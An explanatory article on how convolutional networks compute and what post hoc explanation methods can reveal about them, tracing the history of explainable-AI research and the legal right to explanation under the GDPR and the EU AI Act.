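# Post hoc analysis of what a trained convolutional network has learned, and the legal demand for explanation

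## What a convolutional network learns and what can be asked about it afterwards

A convolutional neural network (convolutional network for short) is a computer model that processes images by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, over them in successive layers. Training on labelled examples sets those numbers, so no programmer decides which properties of an image the network will detect. Post hoc analysis is the attempt to find out, after training, which features the network extracts and which of them drive its decisions. Developers use it to catch mistakes. In some settings, the law also entitles people to an explanation of decisions made about them.

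Convolutional networks were recognising printed characters in the 1990s. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) trace their present popularity to 2012, when one beat the best existing systems at ImageNet, a large contest in classifying photographs.

### From pixels to a probability

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel if the image is grey and three (red, green and blue) if it is in colour. For example, a grey image might be six pixels by six, where 0 means black, 1 means white, and every row is 0 0 0 0 1 1. This image is dark with a bright strip down its right side. A filter for it might be three pixels wide and three high, with every row −1 0 1.

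The network lays the filter over the top left corner, multiplies each of the filter's nine numbers by the pixel underneath, and adds up the products. Every pixel there is 0, so the sum is 0, and it is still 0 one step to the right. At the next step the filter covers 0 0 1 in each of its three rows. Each row contributes 1, so the sum is 3. At the last position the rows read 0 1 1, and the sum is again 3. The filter fits into four positions across and four down (image width minus filter width, plus one), so the result is a four by four grid in which every row reads 0 0 3 3.

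This filter detects an edge with dark on its left and light on its right. Over an evenly lit patch, the −1s and 1s cancel. Over an edge from light to dark, the sum is −3. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0, usually after adding a learned constant called the bias. The resulting number at one position is an activation. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel, which much of the literature calls a feature map, and the filter considered as a detector is a unit.

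Each filter in a layer produces one channel, so the layer's output is a stack of channels. A filter in the next layer slides over the whole stack, with a separate slice of weights for each channel, and sums the results. This lets the network combine simple detectors into complicated ones. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the typical progression: the first layer detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects and then whole objects.

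Between these layers, many networks shrink the channels by pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each block, so with blocks of two by two the grid above becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The pooled grid would have been the same if the bright strip had begun one pixel further right, but not if it had begun one pixel further left, so pooling tolerates only some small shifts.

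Each cell of that pooled grid depends on a square of four by four pixels and on nothing outside it. The square is the cell's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in a network without branches:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which the window of layer $i$ moves. The example has a filter of width 3 moving by 1 and a pooling window of width 2, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Another filter of width 3 on top would double that to 8, because each of its steps spans two pixels. For real networks, Araujo and colleagues compute 195 pixels for AlexNet, the 2012 design, and 483 for ResNet-50, a common design from 2015. The ResNet-50 field is more than twice as wide as the 224-pixel images that such networks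 usually take in, so even a cell in the corner of the last grid can in principle depend on the entire picture. In practice, the pixels near the centre of the field count for much more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off like a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

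The last layers weigh the final channels and add them up into one number per class, the score (or logit). In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a photograph of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf". Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, read such a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. A fixed formula then turns scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question it is the sigmoid,

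$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

so that a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2 means 0.88. The sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Taking two points off a score of 2 brings the probability down from 0.88 to 0.5, whereas taking two points off a score of 10 changes it by less than 0.0003. Anyone who wants to know how much a piece of the image contributed is usually better off looking at the score.

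### Where the filters come from

The edge filter above was designed by hand for the example. Earlier image recognition worked in roughly this way. Engineers designed a feature extractor by hand, and only the classifier on top of it learned from data. A convolutional network learns its filters from data too.

Training needs a large set of images, each labelled with the right answer. The weights start at more or less arbitrary values. The training program feeds in a few images, computes the scores, and uses an error function to measure how far they are from the labels. It then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus (backpropagation) to calculate how much the error would rise or fall if each weight in every filter increased slightly. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then takes the next few images. This continues until the average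 error stops falling. The developers then measure performance on test images they had set aside. According to LeCun and colleagues, the key aspect of deep learning is that "these layers of features are not ...".

The error function only compares scores with labels, so a network can lower the error by using any property of the image that helps predict the label, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a reason. Samek and colleagues mention that when data are scarce, a model can pick up artefacts in medical images that come from image quality or imperfect annotation and have no bearing on the diagnosis. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the network will be used is called a shortcut.

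### Why reading the weights is not enough

All the weights of a trained network are stored in a file, and every step from pixel to score is ordinary arithmetic, so one could try to learn what the network does by reading the weights.

Reading a filter's weights directly more or less works for the first layer, where each filter is itself a tiny picture, but not for higher layers. Even in a network too small for practical use, with three convolutional layers of 16, 32 and 64 filters and 127,318 parameters in all, one third-layer filter consists of 288 numbers, nine for each of the 32 channels below. Those numbers can't be interpreted without knowing what the 32 channels respond to, which in turn depends on the 16 below them. According to *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), typically no single filter corresponds to one concept that a person would recognise,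 and the evidence for a class is spread over many channels and layers. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, write that the architecture and the training procedure interact in ways that nobody can predict in advance, so knowing how a network was built is not enough to tell what it has learned.

There is now some experimental evidence on this, because large language models can read more numbers than a person has patience for. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained small networks of the kind just described and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, but no way to run the network. Claude did well on local arithmetic. It correctly worked out from the stored statistics of one barely trained network that training had stopped after about three updates. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard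 set of small photographs in ten classes, it found the pattern in the last layer that separates vehicles from animals.

Claude was less successful at working out what the classes meant. It also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks that Ahmed had trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. The most telling test used a CIFAR-10 network whose outputs had been renumbered. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it interpreted them by the standard class order and got every pair it interpreted wrong.

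These were mostly single runs with one model, and the earlier report that prompted the work, by Takehi and colleagues, had been much more optimistic about another model, GPT-6 Astra. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated that earlier study with Claude on other kinds of small network, with more attempts and fixed grading rules, and the results were mixed. Claude named the right Atari game from the weights of a game-playing network in 14 of 20 attempts, and it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. Asked which language a text model had learned from, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the three models had learned from English. So some structure can be read from the weights, particularly structure that the reader already knows how to recognise. It is harder to tell from the weights which property of the images a filter detects, which is not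 very surprising, since that depends on the images as much as on the filter. Most current methods therefore run the network and observe what happens.

### Kinds of explanation, and the questions they answer

A post hoc explanation is an account of a network that someone produces after training, without changing the network. Samek and colleagues describe the procedure as taking any model, typically the best-performing one, and analysing it in a second step. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own computation can serve as the explanation. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) characterises these models by a structure simple enough for developers and users to simulate their behaviour. A short list of rules would qualify. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) calls this second approach "ante-hoc", while La Rosa (2024),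 in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, uses the term "self-explainable" networks. Because a post hoc explanation is separate from the network, it can be wrong about it. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the network computes.

An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole network. Samek and colleagues illustrate the local kind with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe. For one sample, the low cement content and young age lowered the prediction, and a large share of blast furnace slag partly offset this. A global analysis of the same network might look for the recipe with the highest predicted strength, which is interesting but of little use to someone with a borderline sample. La Rosa sees a trade-off, since local methods are more precise about a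 single case but their findings may not apply to the next one.

The concrete example is easy to follow because "cement" means something. With images the inputs are pixels, and nobody learns much from hearing that pixel 31,407 counted in favour of pneumonia. An explanation has to be in terms of something larger, and the main questions differ in what that is:

- Which part of this image mattered? The answer is local and usually takes the form of an attribution map, a picture that gives each part of the input a share in the decision.
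- What does this unit respond to? An analyst can collect the images that activate it most, or synthesise one that does so (a feature visualisation).
- Does the network use a concept that a person can name, such as stripes, a wheel or, on an X-ray, a chest drain? Here the analyst brings the concept along and tests for it, often looking for a combination of channels that stands for it, a concept direction.
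- Which features does the network have that nobody thought to name? This needs a method that proposes candidates by itself, and somebody to make sense of them afterwards.
- Which shortcuts did it learn? There is no separate instrument for this one. It takes the other methods, plus knowledge of how the data came about.

La Rosa's categorisation includes two further kinds of answer: similar examples that got the same prediction, and counterfactuals, which show the smallest meaningful change to the input that would have produced a different prediction.

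The questions also depend on who is asking. Ras and colleagues distinguish engineers, who want to know whether the system works as intended, from people affected by its output, who tend to ask how a particular result came about and whether, for example, race influenced it. They also warn that explanation methods have trouble addressing concerns about bias in a network's training data.

### A toy network

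Real networks are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Suppose a classifier looks at chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and its last convolutional layer has just two channels, each a grid of two by two cells. Channel A responds to lung opacity, a whitish area where the air in the lung would normally look dark. Channel B responds to a metal marker that the radiographer places in the corner of the picture. On one particular X-ray the activations are

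$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The network averages each channel, weighs the averages and subtracts a constant to get the pneumonia score:

$$s = \text{mean}(A) + 3\times\text{mean}(B) - 2 = 1 + 3 - 2 = 2$$

The sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.88.

Two assumptions keep the later calculations short. The first is that each cell depends only on its own quarter of the image, so the top left cell of either channel depends only on the top left quarter. The second is that blanking out a quarter sets its cell in each channel to zero and leaves the other cells unchanged.

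The example has a real counterpart in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from American hospitals. The classifiers used images of 224 by 224 pixels and had a last convolutional layer with seven by seven cells per channel and a sigmoid output. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. The metal marker in the corner lit up in that network's heat maps, not in those of the pneumonia classifiers.

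The toy network differs from real ones in more than size. In a real network, the receptive fields overlap heavily, and a blanked-out patch still produces activations, if only because it has edges. The most important difference is that the toy's channels are defined as "lung opacity" and "metal marker", while a real network's channels have only numbers.

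## Why researchers began to open trained networks, and how far legislation drove them

Papers on explaining neural networks often cite the law as a reason for the work, usually the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, adopted in April 2016, restricts, among other things, the decisions that computers may make about people on their own. *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models* (Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues, 2023), for instance, says that regulation has made tools for explaining complex models "an urgent necessity". But research on explaining networks that process images began before the GDPR was adopted, so the regulation did not start it. It is harder to tell how much the law encouraged the research once it was under way, because an American military programme and the success of deep learning also encouraged it at about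 the same time.

### Looking inside before 2016

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the input image that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. Their networks were not convolutional, but the technique works on convolutional networks too. At the time, researchers mostly compared deep networks by numbers such as error rates, and rarely visualized what a network had learned beyond the first layer. Erhan and colleagues wanted to fill this gap and help other researchers "understand more of how and why deep architectures work".

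Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from the network that had won the ImageNet contest the year before. They called the lack of insight into why it worked so well "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and added that without such insight, people could improve networks only by trial and error. When they visualised the first two layers, they found that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. The second layer showed artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They cut the filter width from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 to 2, and the changed network classified ImageNet photographs more accurately.

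In December 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the technique of Erhan and colleagues to convolutional networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) came with free software that displays a network's activations live as the user moves in front of a webcam, which its authors found useful for building intuitions. By June 2016 there were enough methods of this kind to need a classification, which Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) provided in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

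The European Commission published its proposal for the GDPR in January 2012, so a researcher in 2013 could have expected the law before it was adopted. But the proposal came too late to have prompted the 2009 report, and Zeiler and Fergus give scientific understanding and better networks as their reasons in their introduction.

### The summer of 2016

In June 2016, Goodman and Flaxman told computer scientists in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the new law "will also effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. In a later version, they softened "will" to "may", and lawyers soon disputed whether the right existed. The paper reads as a call to work. It presents the law's demands as "good problems to have" and a chance for computer scientists to take the lead, and ends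 with a reminder that the law would take effect in less than two years. But Goodman and Flaxman described interpretability as already becoming an active area of research, and pointed to a workshop on it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

They also noted that, on the surface, the GDPR merely reaffirmed a right to explanation in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. If a legal right were enough to start this kind of research, it could have started at any time in the two decades after the Directive. But the Directive was much easier to ignore. Each member state turned it into national law in its own way, and there was no EU-wide maximum fine. The GDPR applies directly, covers companies anywhere that process EU residents' data, and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. So the GDPR may well have got attention from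 machine learning researchers that the Directive never had, but the research already existed by then.

Two months later, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited bids for a programme on explainable AI (XAI). The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes users such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program has flagged some activity for investigation, or a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions. It attributes the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. Researchers had worked on explaining them since the 1970s. Newer methods, including deep learning, were more effective but harder to explain. The call lists the visualisations by Zeiler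 and Fergus among the "small steps" that researchers had already taken.

At a meeting for bidders the next day, the programme manager, Gunning, said that DARPA expected 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that work began in May 2017 with 11 development teams and one team studying the psychology of explanation. At the planned rates, the 11 development teams would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year for four years.

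Only part of this money went into post hoc analysis. The call sketched three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, building models that are interpretable from the start, and inferring an approximate, explainable model from the inputs and outputs of a finished one. Only the last is clearly post hoc. DARPA also wanted explanations for end users who depend on a system's output, whereas Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures for people who build networks. The teams therefore had to measure whether an explanation improved the user's decisions and helped the user predict what the system would do. According to Gunning and Aha, this focus on end users is also why DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent".

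| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | The EU adopts the Data Protection Directive |
| June 2009 | Erhan and colleagues visualise units in higher layers |
| January 2012 | The European Commission proposes the GDPR |
| 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus, then *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR |
| June 2016 | Goodman and Flaxman write about a "right to explanation" |
| August 2016 | DARPA invites bids |
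| May 2017 | DARPA's teams start work |
| May 2018 | The GDPR takes effect |

### What the publication counts show

Research can begin without the law and still owe most of its growth to it. Two studies have measured the growth by collecting papers.

Three researchers at the CNIL, the data protection authority that enforces the GDPR in France, have studied how the field's vocabulary changed over time. For *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) gathered more than 16,000 publications from Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. They found that terms such as "explainable AI" rose suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability", which had been the usual word. They connect this change with DARPA's programme and not with the GDPR. They had already done so in a conference abstract, *The field of explainable AI* (Berkouk,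 Arfaoui and Pialat, 2024), when their collection held some 12,000 papers. In the most cited papers, they find the GDPR given as an explicit motive from 2017.

They also argue that the field exists largely to answer demands from outside AI research (from the military, regulators, users and the public), and that it serves as a "shield" behind which developers of AI models can carry on, though they don't suggest that anyone planned this. Nearly 60% of the 100 most cited authors on explainability had published nothing on deep learning before they took up explainability. The collection includes only 10 of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

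This is decent evidence about who joined the field as it grew. It fits the beginnings less well, since Zeiler and Fergus were building networks themselves, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2009 report, is one of the best-known figures in deep learning. Berkouk and colleagues present the shield as a hypothesis. The sudden rise in 2016 is also hard to interpret, because if a new name replaces an old one, papers under the new name will seem to appear suddenly even if much of the work is a continuation.

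The other study, *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023), is more explicit about how it found its papers. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts on Semantic Scholar for a list of terms such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature importance", and kept papers that matched at least two. This gave 3,101 papers, and 99 of a random sample of 100 belonged. Curated reading lists added 766. Jacovi then picked 648 by hand from the works these papers cited most, found 709 more by following citations automatically, and removed 25 mistakes, leaving 5,199 papers.

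The later steps matter for the history because the keyword search alone would have missed the papers by Erhan and colleagues and by Zeiler and Fergus, whose abstracts contain none of the search terms. Jacovi acknowledges that the terminology is much younger than the research, and that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that use the expected words.

Jacovi found growth overall, most of it in computer science. Outside computer science, the biggest jumps came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. These matches suggest that law had an influence, but three dates could have other explanations.

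DARPA's call also dates from 2016. Its teams only started in May 2017, so the programme cannot have funded the papers of 2016, although its vocabulary may have spread sooner. Medicine, where doctors have their own reasons to want explanations, shows jumps in the same three years. Machine learning as a whole was also growing fast, so the number of papers on explaining it would probably have risen even without the law or the programme.

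Neither study separates these causes. That would take something like a comparison of European with American papers, or of DARPA's teams with everyone else.

### The reasons researchers gave

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list four reasons for wanting explanations. The first three are to check a system, to improve it and to learn from it. As an example of checking, they describe a model that had learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were less likely to die of pneumonia than healthy people. This was true in the data because doctors had supervised those patients closely, but a hospital that relied on the model would have had more deaths. Explanations can help improve a system because two equally accurate models can rely on quite different features. People can also learn from a system, as Go players did from an unexpected move by the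 program AlphaGo.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller list compliance with legislation last among their reasons for explainability. Under this heading they include responsibility for wrong decisions and the interest of people such as rejected loan applicants in knowing the reason. They write that regulation "may become a driving force" for explainability, which suggests that they did not think it had started the field. Their description of the new right to explanation follows the abstract of Goodman and Flaxman's paper almost word for word.

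Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017), in *Network Analysis for Explanation*, analysed a trained convolutional network and turned its active channels into phrases such as "furry surfaces". Kuwajima worked at Denso, which makes car parts, and the paper opens with safety-critical systems such as automated driving, then mentions DARPA's programme and the GDPR a few sentences later. Even Lisboa and colleagues, who put the law at the centre of their paper, acknowledge that there is often an "intrinsic motivation" to understand a model beyond what the law requires.

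Introductions are imperfect evidence of why researchers chose a subject. Authors use them to persuade readers that the subject matters, and a new law with large fines is persuasive whether or not it influenced their choice. The mentions of the GDPR from 2017 onwards therefore show that it had become a good argument for the research, but not that it caused the research.

### What the law changed

The law's effect is easiest to trace in vocabulary. "Right to explanation" passed from the debate about the GDPR into technical papers within about a year, though "explainable AI" owes more to DARPA. There is less evidence that the law affected funding. A legal deadline plausibly helped researchers justify grant applications, but the large programme described above justified its spending on military grounds.

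The law probably also widened the audience to include regulators, lawyers and the people systems make decisions about. Computer scientists seem to have read little legal scholarship, though. Judging by the listed percentages, computer science papers in Jacovi's collection cite law papers only about 54 times, and 44.4% of those citations are to one article, "Accountable Algorithms". This measure is rough because Semantic Scholar's field labels are unreliable. For example, it files Goodman and Flaxman's paper under mathematics.

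The law also influenced which explanations researchers tried to produce. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) responds directly to the GDPR. It proposes telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision, which does not require looking inside the model. Such an explanation may be just what a rejected applicant needs, but it does not show which features a network has learned, which is what Erhan and colleagues wanted to know in 2009.

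## What explanation the law requires

The phrase "right to explanation", which Goodman and Flaxman helped to spread in 2016, does not occur in the GDPR. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether several of its provisions together create such a right. In February 2025 the EU's highest court decided that they do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds further duties, but most of these start only in December 2027 or August 2028. Neither law covers every image classifier. Whether either law covers a network that reads X-rays depends on who makes the decision and on what the manufacturer intends the network for.

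### The GDPR and the dispute about it

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is the standard example. The right does not apply if a contract makes such a decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, put their side of the case and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

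Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people how their data is used, even if no one asks, and Article 15 gives people the right to ask. Under all three, an organisation that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 must disclose this, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences.

Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22 and adds a right to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. They are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

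Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued against Goodman and Flaxman in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide information around the time they obtain the data. No decision exists yet, so the information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 has the same wording, and they concluded that it has the same meaning, even though a person may well ask after the decision. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and it isn't binding. They added that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding part of the law, but the negotiators kept it only in the recital.

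Selbst and Powles (2017) disagreed, arguing in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and should at least enable that person to use their other rights. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision. Most such models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understood the model and had the input could work out the decision. This is true of a convolutional network but not much help, since nobody understands one that fully.

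Much of the disagreement is about what the information is for. A general description may be enough for someone deciding whether to hand over their data, but someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what happened in their own case.

### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that, despite the refusal, suggested her credit was very good.

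Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her more. The agency went to court, argued that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what she needed:

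- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after.

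The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires that much. The judges held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached about them (paragraph 57), mainly because people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is binding, though Wachter and colleagues may have been right that the recital creates no right by itself.

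The Court's requirements for the content of the explanation were partly looser and partly stricter than the expert's. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). Sending the applicant a convolutional network's weights would therefore not be enough either. The organisation must still explain the calculation, however complex it is (paragraph 61), so a company can't defend itself by saying that its network has millions of weights that nobody can read.

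The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result (paragraph 62). This idea resembles the one in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had written with Russell. But the Court left the finding to the Vienna court, and it was discussing credit profiles of this kind rather than automated decisions in general.

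The suggestion is harder to apply to images. An address or a date of birth is a natural thing to vary, but the personal data in an X-ray are pixels, and someone has to choose a meaningful change to them. In the toy network the choice is easy. Removing the metal marker from the picture would lower the pneumonia score from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. Removing the lung opacity instead would lower them only to 1 and 0.73. A patient who learned this would have strong grounds to object. But the calculation depends on knowing that channel B responds to the marker, and in a real network somebody has to find that out first.

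The right to an explanation still applies when trade secrets are involved. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the contested material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret.

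### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, such as hospitals or employers, who use it. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. In the amended version, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The listed uses include credit scoring, recruitment and border control. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product from Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

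Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions with it. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A provider who knows that a pneumonia classifier relies on one hospital's markers would therefore have to disclose this. The instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", which makes it doubtful that every provider has to build in an explanation tool.

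Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system while it runs. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override it. The article gives "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what may help them interpret the output, without naming any. An attribution map could be one, but neither article requires it.

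Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to the people affected. It covers decisions a deployer makes based on output from an Annex III system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in reaching the decision and the main elements of the decision.

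Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that Article 86 in principle covers any use of an AI system that is apt to influence a decision substantially. It therefore applies to some decisions made by humans, which Article 22 of the GDPR mostly leaves out. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and Wendehorst and Dorffner think the Court of Justice's recent rulings on the GDPR have removed much of the need for it.

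### The new dates, and whether Article 86 already applies

The high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them from August 2026, and papers from before that summer usually give the old date. Sources date the amendment differently because Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and both signed on 8 July, the date in its official title. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Official Journal published it on 24 July and it took effect three days later.

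People have formally had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave that starting date, and the amendment did not change it, because it postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A company could object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. One could answer that Annex III describes the systems clearly enough without Article 6(2), so I would not call the company's objection decisive.

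Article 111(2) is more of a problem because it applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly after a cut-off date. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the cut-off is now the new starting date for the type of system in question. Any Annex III system that produces a decision before 2 December 2027 is already in service before that date. Read literally, Article 86 can't help anyone until then, and even afterwards it won't cover decisions made with older systems whose design hasn't changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since they must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

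A court might read Article 111(2) more narrowly. Its recital mostly concerns letting manufacturers keep selling an unchanged design without new certification, and explaining a decision to someone doesn't require a new design. Still, anyone who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be better off relying on the GDPR. Another practical difficulty is that, as Wendehorst and Dorffner note, people often learn that a high-risk system was involved only because Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell them, and that duty has also been postponed. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* had described the treatment of older systems as a structural gap in the law even before the amendment passed.

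The European Parliament and Council give the late arrival of harmonised standards as a main reason for the postponement. These are technical norms that companies can normally follow to show compliance. Once the Official Journal has listed such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirement. An international technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, has existed since 2025, but following it does not by itself create that presumption. Companies therefore still lack an official criterion for when a network is "sufficiently transparent".

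The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate bill, which has not passed, that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining proposals in the first half of 2027. Until then, the 2016 text of Article 22 applies.

### Which image classifiers fall under these rules

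The GDPR applies only if the image contains personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A photograph of a face or a patient's X-ray does, but a photograph of a circuit board normally doesn't, so the GDPR doesn't require anyone to explain the output of a network that looks for faulty boards.

Under the AI Act, the purpose of the network matters more than how it works. The same architecture can fall under every provision or none:

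| What the network does | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies people at a distance by their faces, where this is legal | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Watches students for cheating during exams | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Evaluates job applicants from video | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Serves as a safety component in managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 | No, Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure |
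| Reads X-rays for a radiologist, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Probably 2 December 2027 | Probably |
| Detects pedestrians for a car's brakes | Not directly, vehicle law applies | No |
| Looks for scratches on finished furniture | Never | No |

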